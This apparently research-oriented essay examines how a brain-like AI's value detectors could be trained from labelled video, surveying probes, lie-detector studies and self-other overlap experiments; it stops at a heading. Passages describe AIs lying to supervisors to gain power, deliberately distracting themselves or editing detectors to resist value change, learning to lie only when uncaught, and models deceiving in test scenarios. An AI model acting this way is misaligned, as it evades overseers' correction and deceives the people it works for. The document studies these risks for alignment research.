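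Missing information can do more lasting harm than a poor order. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures at first, then on sharp ones. The experiment imitates a cataract, which can permanently weaken a child's eyesight if surgeons remove it too late. Networks that switched to sharp pictures early enough recovered, but those that switched later never became as accurate as networks that had seen sharp pictures from the start, even after long normal training. Turning the pictures upside down for the same length of time did no such lasting damage, which suggests that the loss of detail caused the harm, not just the change in the pictures.

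For a brain-like AI, the nearest equivalent of blur would be early experience that leaves out what people know or intend, such as silent clips and very short scenes. If the result carried over, the AI might never represent lying as well as it could have, and later labels couldn't make up for that. But it might not carry over, because brain-like learning might stay flexible for longer than an image classifier does. Either way, the world-model learns from prediction and not from labels, so the finding is mainly about what the AI should watch first and doesn't show that value labels have to come early.

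*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the detector's problem. Nikishin and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot very heavily on its first few experiences and then let it learn normally. The robot's controller never recovered, although it kept collecting new experience. A fresh network learned well from the same data, so the data wasn't at fault. They therefore proposed periodically resetting the network's last layers while keeping the stored experience, and this improved results on many standard tasks.

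Designers could use the same remedy for value detectors. They would store every labelled clip, wipe the detector's weights after the AI had formed an important new concept, replay the clips to the AI and retrain the detector. In the honesty example, this would change the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5. Retraining takes computing time but needs no new labels. Designers would have to do this before the detectors began steering the AI, because wiping them later would briefly leave the AI with no aversion to lying.

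The closest tests of when to introduce value labels are experiments on language models. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score the training text, for example for offensive language, and marked each passage as good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and they then asked it for the good kind. This produced less undesirable text than the usual method, in which a model learns from everything first and gets feedback later. The result is encouraging for labelled video, where the AI would also see bad conduct, clearly marked, while it was still learning about the world.

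*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the underlying data the same and varied when safety measures, such as rewriting harmful passages, began: at the start of pretraining, some way in, or after the halfway point. Safe behaviour generally held up better in models where the measures began earlier, most clearly after further training on harmless material. Probes also separated safe from harmful examples more cleanly in those models. The probe result is more useful for value detectors, because a detector's accuracy is limited by how well the network it reads distinguishes between cases.

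Early lessons can also fade. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about well-behaved AIs to a language model's pretraining and found that the model gave fewer misaligned answers. Further training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

These results are about a different kind of learning, so they don't necessarily contradict the advice to wait. In a language model, the marked text shapes the concepts, and later training can change how the whole network represents an early lesson. A value detector only adds weights to concepts that already exist. Designers could therefore show the AI morally rich stories from the start, so that it forms good concepts, and wait to add the labels that set the detector's weights.

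### An illustrative syllabus

The following syllabus combines these ideas. It is an illustration, and nobody has tried it on any AI.

| Stage | Entry test | Labels used | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rehearsal with throwaway AIs in an invented world | Engineers fail to get forbidden information in or out | The world's writers label its scenes | The same lessons produce decent conduct in several new AIs, including those that win great power |
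| 2. Watching whole series, with most material about AI removed | The recipe has passed rehearsal | None | The AI predicts that a deceived character will act on a false belief, and that the actor who plays a corpse will get up |
| 3. Plain cases | Probes find separate patterns for "is lying" and "seems to be lying" | Moment-by-moment scores for kindness, dishonesty and harm | Detectors give nearly the same scores on new clips after a reset and retraining |
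| 4. Hard cases | Scores on plain cases have stopped changing | Scriptwriters' labels on skilful lies, kind lies and other contrast cases | Skilful lies score as high for dishonesty as clumsy ones |
| 5. Acting in a closed environment | The detectors respond to the AI's own plans as well as to films | Judges' scores, for testing only | The AI behaves the same whether or not it expects anyone to notice |

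Stage 2 might take the AI through a long hospital drama. The designers would pause after a scene like the nurse's comforting lie and check what the AI expected the patient to say when her son arrived. If it expected her to thank him for the call, it would be keeping track of what she believed.

Throughout the first four stages, the designers would also look for signs that the AI was thinking about its own training or the people who label the clips. If they found any before stage 4 was complete, they would discard the AI and start again, introducing the labels earlier or restricting the material further. After two or three restarts, they might find that no AI formed the concept of honesty before the concept of a labeller. Byrnes's doubt would then be right, and the syllabus would have no safe place for stage 3.

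The entry test for stage 3 is the weakest part. It relies on a probe to tell "is lying" from "seems to be lying", but people would have to train the probe on labelled examples, which could mislead it in the same way they mislead the detector. Scriptwriters' labels would help, but not with lies too clever for a scriptwriter to invent.

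## Attaching a label to the right internal thought

A label is a single number. When it arrives, hundreds of concepts may be active in the AI's world-model, and the number doesn't indicate which one the labeller meant. The learning rule changes the weight on all of them, in proportion to how active each one is. Byrnes thinks the brain does much the same, using what he calls a dumb algorithm that credits whatever thought is active at the time. Someone who wins a prize may therefore credit hard work or lucky underwear, depending on which they were thinking about.

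We can calculate how the credit spreads for a simple detector. Arguments about whether the AI would have the right concept at all are mostly theoretical. Researchers have methods for checking this, but have tried them only on image classifiers and language models.

### Helping and warm music

Suppose film-makers always play warm music when one character helps another. In every such clip, "helping" and "warm music" are both active with a strength of 1, and the label for kindness is 1. The weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.25. The first clip raises both weights to 0.25, the second to 0.375 and the third to about 0.44. They settle at 0.5 each. The detector's error is then zero on every clip, so learning stops, even though half the score comes from the music.

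The credit splits evenly only because the two concepts are equally strong. An AI that is still learning about people might represent helping at a strength of 0.2 and the music, which is easy to hear, at 1. The weight on music then grows five times as fast. The weights settle at about 0.19 for helping and 0.96 for music. Helping contributes 0.2 × 0.19, or about 4% of the score, and music contributes the other 96%. For a detector that starts from zero and always sees the same mixture, the share of concept i is

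shareᵢ = xᵢ² / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

so a concept that is five times fainter than another gets one twenty-fifth as much credit.

Adding contrast clips corrects this. In these, the music plays over a landscape where nobody helps anyone, and the label is 0. The detector can fit that label only if its weight on music is zero, so all the credit has to move to helping. The last column of the table assumes that the weights start at zero and the AI watches the two kinds of clip in turn.

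| Strength of "helping" | Weights before contrast cases (helping, music) | Final weights with them | Viewings of each clip for "helping" to get halfway to its final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.19, 0.96 | 5, 0 | About 120 |

A detector takes far longer to link a label to a faint concept, and it ends up giving that concept a very large weight. If the AI later thinks vividly about helping, at a strength of 1, a detector with a weight of 5 will output 5, even though no label was higher than 1. Designers could cap the output or wait until the AI represents helping clearly, which is another reason to let concepts form before labelling starts.

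### The phrase and the thing

Byrnes worried that the pattern recorded for "human flourishing" might represent a person saying the words in a video. This risk seems serious. The spoken phrase is fully active in the AI, but if a character is reading out a company slogan, the idea of flourishing may be only faintly active. With strengths of 1 and 0.2, the spoken phrase would get 96% of the credit.

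In the variant with a single detector, people would label both good examples of flourishing and moments when someone says "human flourishing". This teaches the detector to respond to both, so it is less safe than it sounds. Suppose that in half the positive clips, the idea of flourishing has a strength of 1 and nobody says the phrase. In the other half, the phrase has a strength of 1 and the idea has a strength of 0.2. The detector needs a weight of 1 on the idea to score the first half at 1. It then needs a weight of 0.8 on the phrase to score the second half at 1, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 = 1. A plan to make crowds chant "human flourishing" would score at least 0.8, even if the crowds were not flourishing.

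It would be better to use the phrase only to find candidate neurons, and then to label each clip by what it shows. A clip of a miserable office with the slogan on its wall would get a 0.

### When the learner is thinking about something else

If a concept is inactive when the label arrives, the learning rule does not change its weight. The AI could therefore watch a kind act and learn nothing about kindness because it was thinking about something else.

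Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television programme, when somebody punches him in the back. His attention has to jump to the punch before his brain assigns blame for the pain. Otherwise, he would expect back pain whenever he thought about the programme. He believes the brain mostly gets the order right, though a slight false association may remain.

With labelled video, the label likewise has to arrive after the AI has understood the scene and before it starts thinking about something else. Engineers can correct for slow labellers by attaching each label to the exact frame, but they have less control over how quickly the AI understands the scene. The AI might take several seconds to realise that a character who "forgot" to ask for her money back had chosen not to ask.

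Animals have a way to deal with delays. If a rat feels sick, it comes to dislike whatever it tasted a few hours earlier. Byrnes cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum, who describe how neurons that respond to a taste stay in a flagged state for several hours. The sickness then affects the flagged neurons instead of the currently active ones. Reinforcement learning has an equivalent, the eligibility trace, which gives each concept a fading memory of its recent activity:

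eᵢ(now) = λ eᵢ(a moment ago) + xᵢ

Δwᵢ = η (y − d) eᵢ

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the memory fades. Suppose λ is 0.5 per second, a character helps someone for one second, and the label comes three seconds later. The trace for helping has fallen to 0.5³ = 0.125. If music played throughout those four seconds, its trace is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875, so the music gets 15 times as much credit. A trace lets a late label credit an earlier event, but it gives lasting background features more credit than brief acts. Replaying the moment and giving the label during the replay would usually work better.

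Random lapses of attention do limited harm. If the AI thinks about football during one clip and the weather during another, later clips undo most of the false credit those thoughts receive. Regular habits of thought do more harm. If kind scenes tend to make the AI wonder what the helper will get in return, the detector will add weight to "gets something in return" every time. Designers could reduce the problem by withholding a label whenever the AI's predictions show that it has lost track of the scene.

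The AI might also distract itself on purpose. Byrnes thinks people have no direct control over how their brains assign credit, but do have some indirect control. For example, he can't cry at will, but he can produce a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. An AI that understood the labels and didn't want its motives to change could similarly think about something irrelevant whenever it expected a label. Byrnes adds that an AI might even be able to edit its own detectors, which no human can do.

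### Whether the concept will exist

Contrast cases can move credit to "helping" only if the AI has a concept of helping. AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it will. The hypothesis is that many human concepts summarise information that appears redundantly in many parts of the world, so other capable learners should arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth's example is daytime. If the light is bright outside your house, it's probably bright outside your office too. A learner can save a lot of effort by tracking the one thing these brightness levels share, which people call daytime.

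Wentworth expects an AI to form some concepts that people lack, but he thinks people could learn them. Someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow but would understand it when they saw some.

Kindness seems a reasonable candidate. Knowing that someone is kind helps to predict their tone of voice, how they treat waiters and what their friends say about them. But so does knowing that someone looks kind. The hypothesis therefore gives some reason to expect that a concept of kindness exists, but not that the labels will attach to it rather than to the concept of looking kind.

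Image classifiers provide modest evidence that a label can be attached to the right internal pattern. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) examined networks trained to name objects in photographs. The networks had not been taught "striped" as a category, but Kim and colleagues found a pattern for stripes that the networks used to recognise zebras. In one case, 30 pictures of each concept from an image search were enough to find its pattern.

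The same paper also gives a reason for doubt, because it found that the "arms" concept mattered more than the other concepts tested when a network recognised dumbbells. When earlier researchers asked a network to generate a picture of a dumbbell, the picture included an arm holding the dumbbell. The network had apparently learned a category of dumbbell-with-arm, presumably because the two so often appeared together. That category works for sorting photographs, but it isn't what people mean by "dumbbell". An AI could similarly form a concept of helping-with-gratitude, and then fail to recognise a kindness that nobody noticed. Labelling that concept couldn't separate helping from gratitude if the AI's world-model had never separated them.

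Byrnes finds a more hopeful hint in machine translation. Software can learn to translate between two languages without examples of translated sentences, apparently because the words in each are related to one another in similar ways. If parts of an AI's world-model had the same internal structure as parts of a human-readable one, they would probably describe the same things. The human-readable model could be Cyc, a large hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. He expects the match to be fuzzy, with gaps on both sides, and has only the faintest hope that it could support proofs about what an AI wants.

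Byrnes has other doubts about relying on natural concepts. A capable AI will plan for a future that contains things nobody has seen, such as uploaded minds, and a concept has to pick out the right things there too. Human concepts can also fail to correspond to anything real, as with his example of ghosts. An AI with an accurate world-model would understand that people talk about ghosts, but its model would contain no ghosts. If some moral words work like that, a label for them could attach only to the AI's understanding of how people talk.

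To avoid the problem, one commenter suggested forcing the AI to build its world-model in a form that programmers can read, such as objects in three-dimensional space. Programmers could then refer to a person directly, and the AI wouldn't confuse her with a picture of her. But the commenter conceded that people might be unable to define honesty precisely, and Byrnes thinks objects in space are an unpromising starting point for concepts like that. Programmers would still have to define a lie even if the AI had a perfect record of where everyone stood and what sounds they made.

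### Finding the direction of a concept

The method that Kim and colleagues used to look for stripes could also test what a value detector has learned. They collect pictures that show the concept and random pictures that don't, and record how the network's neurons respond to each. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of responses. The classifier divides the space of possible responses with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, v, points at right angles to this boundary, towards the concept's side.

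Next, they push the network's activity slightly along v and measure how much its output h changes:

S = ∇h · v

If S is positive for a picture of a zebra, slightly more "striped" activity makes the network more confident that the picture shows a zebra. The final score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

That score would need to change for value detectors. A detector that only adds up weighted inputs responds to the same push by the same amount in every thought, so the fraction can only be 0 or 1. In the example with faint helping, both concepts would score 1, although their weights were 0.19 and 0.96. Designers should look at the size of S as well as its sign, an option Kim and colleagues mention.

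A vector can also be meaningless, because even a random set of pictures produces one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and reject any concept whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a network, "dotted" seemed important for recognising zebras until this test ruled it out.

Even a consistent vector may not represent the concept it is labelled with. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. Using that vector to detect the idea of running a company would partly detect suits. For closely related concepts, Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier to distinguish one from the other, instead of from random pictures. For value detectors, this could mean distinguishing "is kind" from "looks kind", if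 the designers had reliable examples of each.

### Captions and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles the problem of telling whether a detector has learned a phrase or the thing it describes. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each, such as "cab". They then trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both. They tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had learned to recognise the object.

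For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the one whose captions were always right. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. Wrong captions worked like the clips of music and did not help. The scores from the concept vectors closely matched these results.

The networks had the same kind of labels for cabs and cucumbers but learned them differently, so the labels alone didn't determine the result. Designers of the labelling scheme therefore couldn't assume that a procedure that worked for deception would also work for kindness, and they would have to check each detector.

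They would also need to choose the check carefully. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps, a popular tool that highlights the pixels a network is most sensitive to, and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident in their wrong answers roughly as often as in their right ones.

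### Testing the probe

A concept activation vector comes from a probe, and a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe trained to read a word's part of speech from a language model's activity could memorise that "walk" is a verb. The probe would then score well even if the model did not represent how the word was used in the sentence.

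Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. They give every word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train a second probe on these made-up labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the second probe can succeed only by memorising. The difference is the selectivity of the probe:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

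Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes for part-of-speech labels were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. This supports keeping value detectors simple, since a more complex detector has more ways to fit the labels without detecting the intended concept.

A kindness detector might memorise characters instead of learning to recognise kindness. To test for this, designers could give each character a random label, use it in every clip where that character appears, and train a control detector on those labels. If the control predicted the random labels nearly as well as the real detector predicted kindness, the real detector might have learned only which characters are kind.

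The test has its own weakness, because low selectivity doesn't prove that the concept is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 94.28% accuracy on real parts of speech and 74.48% on random ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, but a different test had suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be related to anything in the model. A model that keeps track of which word it is reading already contains what a probe needs to look up the word's random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, more cautiously describes low selectivity as a sign that nobody can tell what the probe is using.

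A value detector can be highly selective without detecting the intended value. For example, one that responds to warm music would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. For value detectors, high selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that the model encodes the intended property than the same review suggests.

A more recent version of the test can account for the music. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. Only some of these states work when researchers copy them into another run of the model, and probes are used to predict which ones will. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far along a state was. The control shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. This keeps each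 position's success rate the same, so a probe that had learned only the position would do just as well on the shuffled labels.

All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the control. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a success above a failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average gain was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes had detected a good deal more than position.

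Designers could do the same with music by shuffling the kindness labels among clips with warm music, and separately among clips without it. A detector that beat one trained on the shuffled labels would have learned something besides the music. But designers could use this control only for a feature they already suspected. They would also need some unkind clips with warm music or some kind clips without it, because otherwise shuffling would change nothing.

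### Limiting what the detector can read

Designers could restrict the detector's inputs from the start instead of checking afterwards. Evolution may have done this. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with nausea. Byrnes suggests that the brain's predictor of nausea may receive signals about taste and none about sound. He points out that such limits can speed up learning, and that a more accurate predictor isn't always better for the system it belongs to. A kindness detector without access to the soundtrack could never learn to associate kindness with music, but it would also miss a sarcastic tone of voice.

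A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts that people have named, such as "helping" or "saying something false", and then computes its final output from those scores alone. If a kindness detector worked this way, people could read its few weights and correct a concept's score by hand to see how the output changed.

The drawback is leakage, in which the scores carry information that their names don't suggest. Imagine that the network scores helping at 0.9 when there is warm music and 0.8 when there isn't. Both scores look like a confident yes. But the last step could compute

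kindness = 10 × helping − 8

which gives 1 with music and 0 without. Everything has passed through a concept called "helping", and the output depends entirely on the music.

Leakage is most likely when one training process sets the concept scores and the final weights together, because training reinforces anything that reduces the final error. Engineers can train the concept scores first and then freeze how they are computed, but the scores may still happen to vary slightly with the music. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes these small differences, but it also removes information about how strongly each concept is present. A longer list of concepts makes leakage less useful for reducing the error, but it requires more labelling, and people still have to know which concepts to include.

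### Switching a concept on and off

The most direct test is to change the concept and see what happens. One place to look for an effect is the detector's output. If helping and music each have a weight of 0.5, switching off the music halves the score for a helpful act, which shows that the detector relies partly on music. If the detector only adds up weighted patterns, people could learn the same thing by reading the weights, provided they knew which pattern represented music.

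The second place is the world-model's own predictions, which can help to identify the pattern. In the earlier example, a man tells his neighbour he has no idea who scratched her car. If he is lying well, the AI should expect her to believe him now and to be angry if she later sees the security footage. If engineers switch off the pattern for "is lying", the AI should stop expecting the footage to contradict him, but should still expect her to believe him. In a scene where he lies badly, switching off "seems to be lying" should make the AI stop expecting her to be suspicious, but it should still expect the footage to contradict him. Because the two concepts have different consequences, engineers can use the predictions to distinguish them even if every label in the training set fits both.

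This seems a promising way to strengthen the probe test in the syllabus, because it relies on what the AI has learned about the world instead of on more human judgements. But people still need to know what would follow from a lie, which gets harder as the lies get more sophisticated. The AI may also spread a concept over several patterns, so switching off one may change little. In the experiment on reasoning steps, some internal states failed when researchers copied them to another run, so a failed intervention is weak evidence that a concept is absent. A large change to a pattern can also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour is poor evidence of what the pattern normally does. Engineers should therefore keep the changes within the range that the pattern shows in ordinary scenes.

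### Too many concepts to inspect

All these methods take effort for each concept, and the world-model would have millions of entries that keep changing. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes compares the entries that are hardest to describe to the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming, which the salesperson probably couldn't explain. People would also have to keep pausing the AI to look again, and a less careful company could get ahead by letting its AI run without interruption. Byrnes adds that it makes little difference whether a brain-like AI would be easier to read than a language model, since all these difficulties would remain.

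The objection is strongest against a plan to understand everything the AI thinks. Checking a dozen value detectors is a smaller job. Designers can ignore any entry with no weight and start with the ones that contribute most to the scores. Software can run the switching tests and the controls, leaving people to study the surprising results. Designers would still have to repeat the work when the world-model changes.

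But designers couldn't safely inspect only the largest contributions. Suppose 10,000 entries each add just 0.001 to the kindness score when active. In an ordinary scene, perhaps 20 of them are active and together add 0.02, too little to notice. A plan that activated all 10,000 would gain 10 points, far more than any real act of kindness, and an AI that searches for high-scoring plans might find it. So designers would also have to inspect the highest-scoring thoughts, including strange ones that no clip would prompt.

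## From judging others to governing its own conduct

Suppose the AI's deception detector responds to deception itself, having learned from scenes in which one character deceives another. Once the detector influences valence, the AI will dislike deception. It might then refuse to deceive anyone, or it might want nobody to deceive anyone. Byrnes says he would be pleased to hear of an AI that disliked being deceptive, but if he heard of one that disliked people being deceptive, he would beg its owner to shut it down before it escaped human control and killed everyone.

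An AI that wants to stop all deception is dangerous because people lie all the time, and the surest ways to stop them are to control or kill everyone. If it minded every lie equally, it would lie to its supervisors once to gain the power to prevent a billion lies. Byrnes wants to turn labels on other people's conduct into preferences about the AI's own conduct. He calls this the first-person problem and isn't sure how to solve it. The proposals are theoretical, but experiments on language models are relevant to parts of them.

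### The case for caring about outcomes

An AI that cares about outcomes and not about its own part in them has some advantages. Byrnes points out that people who think too much about their own part compete for credit, dodge blame and excuse themselves for harm they merely allowed.

Byrnes still wants early AIs to have first-person preferences. An AI that considers a bad event much worse when it is the AI's own fault will tend to do nothing when in doubt, which is usually safe. He also thinks this sense of fault is fairly robust in people. If he built a robot that robbed a bank, he wouldn't fool anybody, including himself, by saying the robot did it. An AI with the same sense of fault couldn't get around its aversion to lying by building a second AI to lie for it.

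Byrnes doesn't want to rely on first-person preferences alone. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he debates whether a mixture of pride and concern for outcomes would last. An AI that wanted everyone in permanent bliss, but also wanted to follow society's norms, might slowly shift the norms until they allowed it. He answers that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove.

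### What the labels leave open

Suppose a detector has three input features: "deceiving", "someone else is acting" and "I am acting". In every labelled clip, someone else is acting. The label is 1 if they deceive and 0 if they don't, so the weight on "deceiving" goes to 1 and the weight on "someone else is acting" goes to 0. The weight on "I am acting" never changes, because that feature is never active.

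This detector gives Alice's lie a score of 1. It gives the AI's own plan to lie the same score only if the AI uses the same "deceiving" pattern for both. Otherwise, the AI could hate lies in films and still lie freely itself. Even if the AI does use the same pattern, nothing in the labels makes its own lies any worse than Alice's.

The detector would also respond to the thought of warning Bob, since that thought includes Alice's deception. So the AI might avoid thinking about lies instead of trying to stop them, which would make it bad at recognizing when someone was deceiving its supervisor.

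### Lies that a model chooses to tell

Researchers can easily make a language model lie by instructing it to, but a lie it tells without instruction is a better stand-in for deception in an AI's own plans. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt gave the model a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to answer honestly, make something up or leave something out. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had done so. Luikham then trained probes to tell deceptive answers from honest ones.

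| Lies used in training | Lies used in testing | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |

The last row is the best result from several arrangements, so it is less encouraging than it looks. When the task also included identifying the type of deception, probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Luikham studied one model in scenarios that another language model had written.

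*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much worse result. Its detector separated instructed lies from the truth almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies told by a model with 8 billion parameters, and 2% of those told by one with 70 billion. The cut-off was only part of the problem, because when the detectors compared a spontaneous lie with a truthful answer to the same prompt, they scored the lie higher only 53% to 72% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on the model's own answers did better than those trained on an existing dataset. The paper doesn't treat the missed lies as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because they were subtle. But a capable AI's lies would probably be subtle too, so this explanation offers little reassurance.

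A detector can also fail when a model plays a character. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three models, which answered both as themselves and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the characters' false answers. The probes did especially badly when true and false answers followed the same instruction to play a character, because the instruction then couldn't help distinguish them.

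Some of the probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience. In one test, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One response gave the right answer in round brackets, and another gave a wrong answer in square brackets. A probe that tracked obedience would rate the wrong answer higher. Every existing probe failed at least one of three such tests, but a new probe passed them all after training on simple facts that included answers that conflicted with instructions. A value detector with this fault would make an AI averse to disobeying and comfortable with lying on request.

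None of these experiments tested the full step from the AI watching Alice lie to the AI planning its own lie. That step is probably larger than the one from instructed to spontaneous lies.

### Labelling the AI's own acts

The obvious remedy is to let the AI act and have people label what it does. Byrnes calls this scary. The AI might do something dangerous before it has learned not to, and people can't label a lie as a lie if they believe it.

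Suppose two features of the AI's plans are "I am lying" and "they will find out". When people catch a lie, both features are active and the label is 1. When they miss one, only "I am lying" is active and the label is 0. The weights that fit every label are 0 for "I am lying" and 1 for "they will find out", so the AI learns to lie carefully.

Designers could set traps in which the AI sees which of two cups hides a coin, has a reason to lie about it, and believes that nobody else knows. If it lies, the label is 1 even though it didn't expect anyone to find out, so some of the weight has to move to lying itself. This works only while the AI doesn't suspect a trap, and designers can set traps only about facts they know. Byrnes suggests that an AI wanting both to be honest and to avoid getting caught might be good enough if it also held back when unsure, but he still thinks the method is fraught.

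Researchers already do something similar with language models. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) scores models' conversations on five measures of deception, including a count of falsehoods, and uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to make the models less deceptive. This training can only discourage deception that the measures detect.

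### Finding the AI's idea of itself

Byrnes also suggests using interpretability tools to find out how the AI represents itself, and then manipulating its thoughts accordingly. He doesn't work out the details. One version would add a detector for "I am the one doing this" and multiply the two outputs:

penalty = deception score × self score

Alice's lie would then get a penalty of 1 × 0 = 0, and the AI's own lie a penalty of 1 × 1 = 1, so the AI would gain nothing by policing others. Labels for the self detector would be reliable and easy to collect, because the AI's software can record when it sends a message or moves a robot arm and when it is only watching. The detector could be trained on harmless actions.

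The boundary of the self is hard to define because the AI might have an assistant, a copy of itself or a second AI that it had built. If a lie told by the second AI gets a self score of 0.3, the penalty falls to 0.3, and a planner looking for the least-penalised lie would have the second AI tell it. Designers would have to teach the detector the kind of responsibility in Byrnes's bank-robbing example, and software records can't provide labels for that.

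### Making self and other more alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried almost the reverse. They trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly, partly because brain studies have found more of this overlap in unusually altruistic people.

Their test puts the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one that both of them want to steal. Only the model knows which room is which, and Bob asks it where to look. Sending him to the cheap object counts as deception.

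The models didn't train on this scene. They trained on pairs of short fragments. In one fragment, "you" want to steal an item and must suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and you must suggest a room to Bob. Training reduced the difference between the model's internal activity on the two:

D = average of (a_self − a_other)²

where a_self and a_other are the activities of the same unit in one layer of the network. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model five times and tested each result on 250 versions of the burglar scene. They also tried a "Treasure Hunt", in which the model could mislead a rival.

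| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After training | After training, in the Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect. They lost little general ability in training and could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own at least 95% of the time. The deception rate before training may depend on the set-up, since the abstract of another version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives Mistral's rate as 95.2% before training and 15.9% after. In a separate experiment, a simulated agent that earned reward by luring another into a trap came to behave much like an honest one, even though it was still rewarded for luring.

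Byrnes was unimpressed, because anyone who wants the expensive object would send themselves to the room that contains it. He thought a model trained to treat both questions alike would naturally give Bob the same answer. Vaiana replied that the training fragments don't mention what is in the rooms, and that the training pulls the two representations towards each other equally, so the model could just as well have started sending itself to the wrong room. But he agreed that the team had not compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning or shown that it generalises robustly to other behaviour.

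More overlap would both help and hinder value detectors. If the AI represented its own lies and Alice's in the same way, labels on Alice's lies would carry over to its own. But the designers need the AI to distinguish them, so that it governs its own conduct and leaves other people's alone. Also, Carauleanu and colleagues increased the overlap between advice to oneself and advice to Bob, not between one's own lies and somebody else's.

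### From approval to pride

Human social instincts somehow seem to solve the first-person problem. For example, a teenager whose friends all wear green lipstick starts wanting to wear it herself. Byrnes attributes such changes to Approval Reward.

Suppose Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. Carol admits a mistake, Doris looks pleased with her, and Carol's brain produces a reward. Carol is thinking of herself being honest at that moment, so that thought gains valence. Later she gets a fainter reward just from imagining what Doris would think, and Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride. He wouldn't be surprised if people imagined such reactions 10,000 times a day. A label on a film can't have the same effect, because it arrives while the AI is thinking about Alice rather than itself.

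Sympathy Reward works the same way whoever made the friend happy, so it gives an AI a preference about outcomes rather than about its own conduct. It can also apply to the wrong things, so an AI might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. An AI could also learn to shut out a person whose suffering is too painful to think about, as people sometimes do.

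*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives Byrnes some independent support. It argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so helped to pass on norms. But it counts any regularity in behaviour as a norm, so it gives more support to the claim that approval changes behaviour than to the claim that it makes people proud.

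Copying the human route could also bring back the urge to police other people. According to *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the human capacity for norms includes both following norms and punishing people who break them. Byrnes's theory predicts this, because Carol can also impress Doris by getting angry at a liar. But in his account, the anger draws on the two hostile drives he would leave out of an AI. Without them, an AI might think less of liars but have no wish to punish them. This is speculative, since nobody has yet found the brain circuits his theory requires.

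### Being honest and looking honest

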